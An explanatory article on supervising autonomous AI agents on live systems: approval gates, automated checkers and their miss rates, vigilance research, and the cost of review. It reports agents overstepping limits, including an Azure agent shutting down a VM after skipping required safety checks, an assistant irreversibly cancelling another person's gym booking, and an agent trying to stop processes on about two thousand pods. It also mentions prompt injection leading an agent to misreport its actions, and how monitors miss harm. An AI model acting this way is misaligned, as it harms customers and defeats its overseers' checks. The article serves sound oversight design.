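# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents in operations: checking the automated checker and staffing the control room

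## What supervising agents on live systems involves

Human oversight of AI agents in operations means watching, limiting and correcting AI systems that run other systems, such as servers, computer networks, vehicles and payment services. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools or machines without a person directing each step. A live system is one in real use, where actions affect customers, equipment or data. An agent that restarts the server behind a payment page is working on a live system, unlike an assistant that drafts code on a developer's laptop.

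The supervisor is the person on duty who watches the agents, answers their requests and can stop them. For decades, power stations and railways have employed supervisors to watch automatic equipment. AI agents take many more actions than that equipment and have much more freedom in choosing them. One agent at Microsoft can make hundreds of tool calls (single uses of a software tool) in one incident and change its plan between any two of them, according to the engineers who build it (*Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, August 2026). Nobody can read at that pace, so organisations add a checker, an automated system that examines the agents' actions and allows, blocks or reports them.

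### What an operations agent does

Microsoft's agent works on Azure, the company's cloud service, and does part of the job of the engineers who keep online services running. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. because an application is running short of memory. The agent acknowledges the alarm, finds memory use at 94% after a two-hour climb, checks that nobody has recently released new software, and looks up an earlier incident that a restart resolved. It proposes a restart and, once a person approves, restarts the application, confirms that memory use has dropped to 42% and closes the incident. Microsoft describes this as happening while the customer sleeps, but in the mode the example uses, somebody has to be awake to approve the restart. Amazon's counterpart, the AWS DevOps Agent, also starts investigating when an alarm arrives, without being asked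 (InfoQ, 2026).

In a security team, agents work on warnings from tools that look for intruders. Google Cloud offers an agent that investigates these warnings on its own, gathers evidence and returns a verdict with an explanation. It can also help automate closing them. If a closed warning was real, the intruder stays inside, so a wrong verdict can do as much damage as a wrong command. According to the trade outlet TechInformed, Google pairs its agents with playbooks (fixed procedures written in advance) that keep high-impact responses under the control of human analysts.

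A robotaxi is an autonomous agent whose software steers and brakes. When the car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as a road crew waving traffic onto the wrong side of the street, it can request guidance from a remote operator.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked on remotely operated undersea machines, called this division of labour supervisory control long before language models. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defined it as a situation in which a person uses a computer to help interpret what is happening and sets subgoals, which a computer then tries to reach automatically.

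Supervision involves two loops that run at once. In the inner loop, a computer measures the state of the machinery, acts on it, measures again and corrects, without the person taking part. Engineers call this closing the control loop. In the outer loop, the person reads displays and sends new instructions. In the memory incident, the inner loop consists of measuring memory, restarting the application and measuring again. The outer loop includes the approval and any decision the next morning about whether such restarts should need approval. Sheridan noted that a slow or low-bandwidth link usually separates the computer the supervisor uses from the computers that do the work, so the supervisor sees events late and in less detail.

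Sheridan gave the supervisor six tasks. Applied to agents they come out roughly as follows:

- plan what the agents should achieve;
- teach them, which today means writing instructions and setting permissions;
- monitor them as they carry the instructions out;
- discover when an agent has failed or has finished;
- intervene, by taking over or by giving new instructions;
- learn from what happened.

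Sheridan's later version of the list, in *Automation*, puts diagnosing problems fourth. Diagnosing a problem is harder than noticing it, since a supervisor may see that an agent has gone wrong without knowing why. Sheridan also compared studying the supervisor's job to studying management, and doubted that a single model could cover either. The comparison is useful when drawing up a rota, because people who only watch screens cover just the middle of the list. Somebody still has to do the planning, teaching and learning.

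Training people to supervise agents is hardest when the agents are built on language models. Microsoft's team had instructed its agent to shut down a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a remembered case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down. The agent had permission to do this and the command was an ordinary one, so a supervisor who looked only at the command would not have seen that two checks were missing.

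### Where the person stands

Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, found the same problem among programmers. One programmer had seven agents running in parallel windows when he spoke for RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, and a colleague said such a screen doesn't show what the agents are doing or how their work relates. The researchers conclude that the useful question is what kind of loop the human should be in. For live systems, there are three main answers.

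**Approving each action.** An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse the action it proposes. Azure's agent has a review mode with Approve and Deny buttons, but they appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post a message to a team without asking, unless the customer adds further controls. Microsoft describes review as the default mode and recommends it for incidents on live systems, yet it lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. A manager could therefore believe that people approve every change when the plan in use lets the agent act without approval.

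In **supervision by exception**, the agent acts on its own, and a person hears of an action only when something flags it. A flagged action or session that reaches the supervisor is called an alert. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" close to this pattern. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, examines each tool call. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval each time. An agent that acts and reports afterwards is supervised by exception only if something sorts its reports. Otherwise, the supervisor must read all of them or leave them unread.

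**Setting limits beforehand.** A person decides in advance what the agent can reach, then plays no part while it runs. Azure's agent starts with read-only permission. Customers can then let it change a single resource, a group of resources or everything under a subscription. Whatever they grant, it never runs delete commands, and it blocks every command to the store that holds passwords and keys. These limits don't require anyone to stay alert while the agent runs, but they only prevent harms that someone foresaw. They would not have protected the virtual machine, because shutting machines down was part of the agent's job.

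Most real arrangements mix these. Microsoft's team lets its agent read without asking, requires approval for changes and blocks deletions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes giving AI full autonomy for routine work, having it make proposals under human supervision when risks are moderate, and leaving high-stakes decisions to a human. It adds that the person must understand enough to make an informed choice and have time to make it, a condition that is easy to lose in practice. A supervisor who presses Approve without that understanding or time has the authority to control the agent but does not exercise it.

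Requiring approval for every action is a poor way to supervise a busy operation. Microsoft's team observes that if every meaningful action needs approval, people are still running the system "one click at a time". People also review less carefully as they approve more actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

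### An invented operation

Suppose a company runs its online service with AI agents that restart servers, change network settings, close security warnings and issue refunds. Together they take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 would do harm, such as refunding the wrong account or shutting down a machine that customers are using. A checker reviews the agents' actions before they reach the live systems, and a small staff of supervisors in a control room handles what it flags, day and night. These numbers are invented for illustration.

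A million actions a day is about twelve per second. If a person could judge each one in ten seconds, which is optimistic for a change to a network, reviewing them all would take about 2,800 hours of work a day, or nearly 350 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Most of them would review nearly 3,000 actions in a shift without seeing a harmful one. The automated checker therefore reviews the actions instead, and the company's safety now depends largely on how often the checker is wrong.

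### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000, or one in 10,000. In the table, the checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Like the rest of the example, these figures are invented.

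| | Harmful actions (100 a day) | Harmless actions (999,900 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags the action** | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 9,999 |
| **Checker lets it through** | Miss: 10 | Correct pass: 989,901 |

Harmless actions are so common that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alerts a day. Supervisors receive 10,089 alerts in total, of which 90 are real, or about one in 112. Although the checker flags 1% of harmless actions, 99% of its alerts are false. People often confuse these two percentages, so a vendor who quotes a "false-positive rate" should explain which one it is. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the day's alerts to about 1,090, with one in twelve real, but the checker would still miss ten harmful actions.

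Judging a checker requires figures for both columns of the table, and published figures often fill one or neither. TechInformed noted that Google had disclosed how many warnings its security agent handled and how much analysis time it claimed to save, but not its false-positive rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of people with a checker, in this case a classifier. It covers only the harmful column, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), a miss rate of about 86%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a miss rate of 11%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the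 testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at stake, but the gap is still wide.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence, because when harm is rare, a careful reviewer and an inattentive one can both approve nearly everything. In the invented operation, 99.99% of actions are harmless, so a flawless reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. The vendor could use the planted commands to tell careful reviewers from inattentive ones, because it knew the right answers in advance.

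The same holds for the checker. Supervisors can identify a false alarm when they review it, but a miss is recorded among 989,901 correct passes and looks like any of them until the damage appears. A quiet night may mean that the agents behaved well, or that the checker has stopped detecting some kind of harm. Somebody therefore has to test it by sending it harmful actions, made safe for the purpose, and counting how many it lets through. The count depends on which actions the testers choose, and is most likely to mislead if those look nothing like the hundred harmful actions the agents would really take. In tests where the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warned against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic.

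## Estimating what a human supervisor will catch

In the invented operation, supervisors receive 10,089 alerts a day, of which 90 are real. Their detection rate, *h*, is the share of those 90 that they recognise and stop. They stop 90*h* harmful actions a day, and 100 − 90*h* get through, including the ten that the checker never flagged. If *h* is 90%, 19 harmful actions a day reach the live systems, and if *h* is 30%, 73 do. Planners who specify only that "a person reviews every alert" are assuming that *h* is 100%, and experiments on people who watch machines don't support that assumption.

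Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate the steps they know how to specify, so the operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires an understanding of the process, which people build by running it and seeing the results, but now the automation runs it. It also requires knowing what state the process is in, which takes time to work out. An operator who steps in only when something strange has happened therefore needs more skill than before but gets less practice. For example, if an agent has handled a company's server restarts for a year, the engineer it wakes at night has to judge an unusual restart without having done any that year.

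Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep monitoring something effectively when very little happens. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, suggests keeping this in mind before relying on a human driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

### Watching when little happens

Bainbridge's evidence came from work that began in the Second World War. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more radar blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

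In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank white face in equal steps, one a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low. A half-hour break restored it fully. A telephone message urging the watchers to try harder also improved detection sharply, but warning them of a "danger zone" in which to expect more signals had no effect.

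Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies put it at about 10% in the first half hour and say it is slower after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. The watchers detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start and between just over 50% and 75% after an hour or two. They had about 30 signals an hour to find. The invented control room gets fewer than four real alerts an hour, mixed in with more than 400 false ones, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are scarcer.

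The half-hour limit is only a rough guide for a control room, where the displays are more complicated than a clock face. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, though they missed signals throughout. But Jerison found that with three displays, detection began to fall from the first signal. The National Academies call the conflict perplexing and leave it unresolved.

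Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong in the watcher. They usually analyse these experiments with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). Watchers may miss signals because their sensitivity falls and they can no longer see the difference, or because their criterion rises and they hesitate to report what they still see. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion had moved during a watch, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* takes seriously a third possibility, that the watcher has stopped looking.

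### When harm is rare

An alert stays on the screen until the supervisor decides, unlike a skipped step on a clock. Airport X-rays and mammograms also stay in view until the examiner decides, yet people still miss more when there is seldom anything to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. In the invented operation, 0.9% of alerts are real, which is close to the 1% condition.

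Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar test on 20 young adults and also recorded their false alarms, which makes it possible to work out whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of tools found, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion, *c*, is −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]. A higher *c* means a greater readiness to answer "nothing there". Applied to the average results of the ten people who worked under ordinary conditions, the formulas give:

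| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity, here the ability to tell a tool from a toy, hardly changed as tools became rare, but people became more inclined to answer "no".

The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed only 10% of tools even when tools were rarest, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. An undo button would be easy to add to a control room, but it may not be enough when problems are hard to spot. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used realistic images of bags, where guns and knives are harder to find, and people still missed more weapons when weapons were rare,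 though they could correct their answers. Undoing an approval also helps only if the agent has not yet acted on it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. Supervisors get this kind of feedback when they dismiss thousands of alerts and are promptly told each time that the alert was false.

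Mind wandering may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

An average detection rate can also hide a kind of harm that supervisors almost never catch. Players of Airport Scanner, a phone game about screening luggage, looked for 78 kinds of banned item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose 89 of the day's 90 real alerts are wrong refunds and one is a network change that exposes customer data. That change is one alert in 10,000. Supervisors could miss it every time without noticeably lowering their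 average.

### When the automation is usually right

People who watch a clock or screen luggage judge what they see, but a supervisor also has the checker's result and the agent's account of what it is doing, and both are usually right. Psychologists call it automation complacency when a person checks an automatic system too little, and automation bias when a person follows its advice instead of their own judgement.

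Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appears when people have other work that competes for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. In a 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed the system's failures less often when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They noticed failures well when watching the system was their only task.

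An automated checker can fail by giving wrong advice, such as labelling a harmful refund "low risk", or by giving no advice, such as raising no alert for that refund. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure when they first occurred after a long run of correct operation. They used wrong advice to test for automation bias and missing advice to test for complacency. Tests of control room supervisors should include both. A test with only correctly labelled alerts would leave out the cases in which the label misleads people.

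Automation also affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing now and where it is heading. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine did. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and recovered less well from failures. These problems were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as AI agents do.

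Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. This is a fair objection to using a number from the meta-analysis, but a weaker reason to expect the effect to disappear with AI agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents are opaque, change as they run and delegate work to other agents, and that each of these traits makes it harder for an operator to keep an accurate picture of the system.

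### The 1,053 testers

None of these experiments involved an AI agent asking for permission. In a study that did, Anthropic's vendor inserted one dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions. This study is the closest available measurement of the supervisor's task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because the vendor had changed only the text of the permission prompt.

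The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%, and they stopped only six commands that the classifier let through. Allowing only for chance, the true detection rate for testers of this kind could be anywhere from about 11.5% to 15.7%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

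Rarity alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. One dangerous command in a session of 50 prompts is 2% of the total, the same proportion as in Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition, where people missed 31%. The comparison is loose because reading a command is a different task from finding a hammer. Still, two other features of Anthropic's study may account for much of the gap. The testers had coding to finish, and competing work breeds complacency. They also had nothing of their own at stake.

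Fatigue is a plausible cause of the fall from 17% to 5%, but the study can't confirm it because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in the late group.

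Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make the count wrong, and sampling error cannot explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the study tested people who had to handle prompts while doing something else, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a supervisor whose whole job is to review alerts would catch.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic's second comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database; and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. Harm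 at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and the auto mode rate was lower at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions and 24 in each did serious harm. If monitoring flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the groups were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each group, so readers cannot rule this out.

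Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions by hand when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would raise the manual figure even if they reviewed every command carefully. But cautious people may also prefer manual approval, which would lower it. Only random assignment could separate the effect of the mode from the effects of who chose it and what they used it for.

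Having a model grade the sessions adds another uncertainty, and Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against those of human reviewers. If the model made the same errors in both groups, the comparison might still hold, but auto mode sessions contain blocked commands and changes of route that manual sessions don't, and those could affect the grades. The session comparison has realistic conditions, unlike the controlled study, but it lacks that study's count of a known event, so it adds little to an estimate of *h*.

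### Would a trained operator do better?

There are good reasons to expect engineers in a control room to catch an agent's mistakes. An engineer who runs a payment service knows which machines customers depend on and which commands are normal at three in the morning. Engineers also answer for the outages they cause, and in a control room they have no coding task to get back to.

Research on baggage screening gives this some support. In a laboratory search test reported by Duke University (2013), 206 professional screeners from the US Transportation Security Administration were much slower than students and other civilians, but less sloppy. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had people practise finding knives in X-rays over five sessions. Their sensitivity improved entirely because they became better at recognising knives, not because they scanned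 the bags more effectively. A supervisor who has seen twenty wrong refunds may therefore spot the next one sooner, without getting any better at looking for a kind of harm they haven't been shown.

Training does not seem to protect people from the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

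The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff point to an earlier radiology study with a similar result and suggest that time matters, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas their own participants answered in under three seconds. But *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, estimates that about half the cancers missed in breast screening are missed because they are rare. If time protects radiologists, a supervisor who has a minute for each alert should do better than one who has five seconds, whatever their training.

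All this evidence concerns images, and none of these studies tested trained operations staff on an agent's requests in a system the staff run themselves. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented practices for testing and evaluation, but did not study whether people can supervise agents, because that would require experiments on people. They warn that an operator's presence is not enough to establish human oversight. A company may well be right to expect its engineers to outperform Anthropic's testers, but it will have to measure how well they do.

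### Arriving at a number

A planner who has no measurements yet can use rates from the studies and see how much the result depends on which rate is chosen. The table shows the results of applying four of these rates to the invented operation.

| Borrowed detection rate | Real alerts stopped (of 90) | Harmful actions that get through (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 70%: tools in 1% of pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 63 | 37 |
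| 27%: banned items seen less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science) | 24 | 76 |
| 13.6%: all paid testers (Anthropic) | 12 | 88 |
| 5%: paid testers after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 4 or 5 | 95 or 96 |

The range is too wide for a forecast but useful for testing a design. If the company can tolerate 40 harmful actions a day, the arrangement works only under the estimate in the first row, which comes from people looking at pictures of household objects. In that case, the planner should assume that the arrangement fails until the company's own supervisors show otherwise.

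The company can measure supervisors' detection rates with seeded tests, which are known harmful cases that it makes safe and mixes in with the normal alerts. Supervisors should know that the tests exist but not which alerts they are. The company also has to record how many harmless actions supervisors refuse, since a supervisor who refuses everything has a detection rate of 100% but blocks 9,999 harmless actions a day. It should also record the hour of the shift and the kind of harm, because an average can hide poor detection in the final hour or a type of harm that everyone misses.

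Tests must stay rare. Adding 90 a day would double the proportion of real alerts, from 0.9% to about 1.8%, and supervisors would probably catch more than they do on an ordinary day. But with few tests a day, a reliable estimate takes time. If supervisors catch 14 of 20 tests, or 70%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. At five tests a day, 200 tests take 40 days and give only one figure for the whole room. Separate figures for refunds and network changes would each need about 200 tests.

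## Choosing which actions wait for a person

Waiting for a supervisor's approval may still be worthwhile even if the supervisor misses most harmful actions, provided a mistake would do serious damage and the delay would do little. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions meet that test, and financial regulators now ask banks to do so. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, issued final guidance on AI. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, under the guidance firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

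TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the FSB's June draft proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. An amount is easy to check, but in the invented operation this trigger would cover only the refunds. It would not apply when an agent shuts down a customer's machine, because that moves no money.

### A procedure for sorting actions

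The company starts by listing what its agents can do, then splits each entry until every action in it should be treated the same way. "Issue a refund" is too broad because it includes both returning $15 to the card used for the purchase and sending $20,000 to an account nobody has used before. The company then decides how to treat each entry based on four properties.

**Reversibility.** SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations. It cancelled the one ahead of his and then could not restore it. Engineers should test whether an action can be undone, even one that seems as easy to reverse as cancelling a booking, and time how long the undo takes.

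**Time until harm.** Suppose a wrong network setting cuts customers off within two minutes, while supervisors need ten minutes to notice and five to change it back. The company can undo the change, but only after customers have been offline for 13 minutes, so it should treat the change as irreversible. It should also consider how long an action can wait. A restart that would end an outage loses value with every minute it waits for approval.

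**Number of systems affected.** Stopping one process on one server is routine, but an agent inside Anthropic tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs that run together). Anthropic says its classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The count should include repeated actions, since one faulty rule can wrongly refund $20 to each of a thousand customers.

A supervisor's approval is useful mainly when the supervisor knows something the automated checker doesn't, such as that a customer phoned an hour ago to ask that a certain machine stay on. If the supervisor sees only the log entries that the checker has already processed, approval adds little except delay. The company should add any of this missing knowledge it can write down to the checker's input. Anthropic strengthened its classifier against Apollo Research's attacks mainly by giving it more information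 about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

Other lists overlap with this one. Certavixx Technologies' response to the FSB's consultation proposed materiality, autonomy, reversibility, connectivity and speed of propagation. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, named customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. These criteria mostly measure how bad a mistake would be. A company that uses only them will make high-stakes actions wait for a person, even where that person has no way to recognise a mistake.

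The table runs from the loosest control to the strictest. An action that affects many systems at once moves down one row.

| Class of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The company could still undo it at the next scheduled review | Merging two duplicate support tickets | Later review |
| Harm would come sooner, but a supervisor who received an alert could still undo it in time | Restarting one of several identical servers | Supervision by exception |
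| Nobody could undo it in time, the action can wait, and a person knows something the checker does not | Refunding $20,000 to a new account | Approval gate |
| Nobody could undo it in time, and either it cannot wait or no person knows more than the checker | Deleting the backups | Prior limit: the agent lacks the permission, or has it only for small amounts |

The second row needs care because a checker misses some harmful actions, and those raise no alert. If a missed action could cause a loss the company cannot accept, the action belongs in a lower row.

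### Deciding at the moment of action

Sorting actions by type ignores what is unusual about a particular action. It treats the fortieth $80 refund to the same account in an hour the same as the first. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a framework for judging each action as the agent proposes it. MAS developed SAFR with banks and technology firms.

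Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how a system checks an agent's proposed action. The agent submits the proposal in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system first checks the agent's identity against a register, then looks up the rules that apply, which may come from regulation, company policy or the customer's own instructions. The disposition engine compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" means letting the action proceed while flagging it for monitoring. The system then stores the decision and its basis in a tamper-evident log.

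According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), the engine weighs reversibility, financial materiality, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Only a runtime check can measure novelty, and it needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison. A company that doesn't know how many refunds its agents usually issue in an hour cannot tell whether forty is unusual.

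SAFR has a weakness when the agent writes its own envelope. Boksic reports that the MAS paper acknowledges that an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input could make it give a false but consistent account of what it did. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. His employer sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound without the product. Fintech News Singapore mentions a version of SAFR in which a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing calls, which would at least show the checker what the agent actually requested.

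The MAS paper also criticises how firms escalate decisions today. In a passage that Boksic quotes, it describes escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". Boksic adds that these have no deadline and leave no audit record. An approval gate needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when nobody answers. For actions in the third row of the table, the safe rule is to refuse, since the company put them there because they can wait.

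SAFR creates no legal duty, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will eventually ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary documents.

### What a gate is worth

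A gate is worth the loss it prevents minus the cost of operating it. For one action, the expected value is

*p* × *h* × *L* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *h* is the supervisor's detection rate, *L* is the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of the review.

In the invented operation, *p* is 1 in 10,000. If *h* is 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, and *L* is $100,000, the review prevents an average loss of 0.0001 × 0.136 × $100,000 = $1.36. A review that takes 30 seconds of a supervisor's time at $100 an hour costs $0.83, so the company gains $0.53. If *L* is $10,000, the review prevents an average loss of only $0.14 and still costs $0.83. With these figures, the review breaks even when *L* is about $61,000.

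The result depends heavily on whether the checker has looked at the action first. With the invented operation's checker in place, a 30-second review prevents these average losses:

| Action under review | Chance of harm | If harm costs $10,000 | If harm costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, before the checker sees it | 1 in 10,000 | $0.14 | $1.36 |
| An action the checker has flagged | 1 in 112 | $12.13 | $121.32 |
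| An action the checker has passed | 1 in 99,000 | $0.01 | $0.14 |

Reviewing flagged actions is worth the cost even if the supervisor misses 86% of the harm. Reviewing passed actions isn't worth it at either loss amount, even though they include the ten harmful actions the checker missed. A gate on passed actions is justified only for those with much larger losses or much higher risks than average, which the sorting procedure should already have found.

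The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing harmless actions. If supervisors refuse 1% of them and each refusal costs $50 in delay and rework, the average review costs another 50 cents, which nearly eliminates the 53-cent gain. Adding gates can also lower *h*, making the existing gates less effective. At the 5% that Anthropic's testers managed late in long sessions, a review meant to prevent a $100,000 loss saves only 50 cents on average.

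Estimates of *p* and *L* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the calculation cannot settle a case as close as $1.36 against $0.83. It is more useful for finding gates that lose money by a wide margin and for showing how good a supervisor would have to be. The calculation also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100,000, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt. Pan adds that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the people there rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

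### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That would make sense, because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, while a command to delete a folder may be right or wrong depending on the commands around it.

Reviewing a whole plan can also cost less than approving each action separately. Suppose a plan covers 50 actions and one action in 10,000 is harmful, so about one plan in 200 contains a harmful action. If reading the plan takes five minutes, it costs $8.33. When a harmful action would cause a loss of $10,000, the review pays for itself once supervisors catch 17% of the harmful plans. Approving the same 50 actions one at a time, at 30 seconds each, pays for itself only if they catch 83%.

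The rejection rates don't prove that people catch more harm in plans. A user may reject a plan because it is incomplete or because another design would be neater, without preventing any damage. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do, in which case even perfect reviewers would reject more of them. A company could test this by putting the same harmful step into some plans and some single requests at random, then comparing how often supervisors catch it in each.

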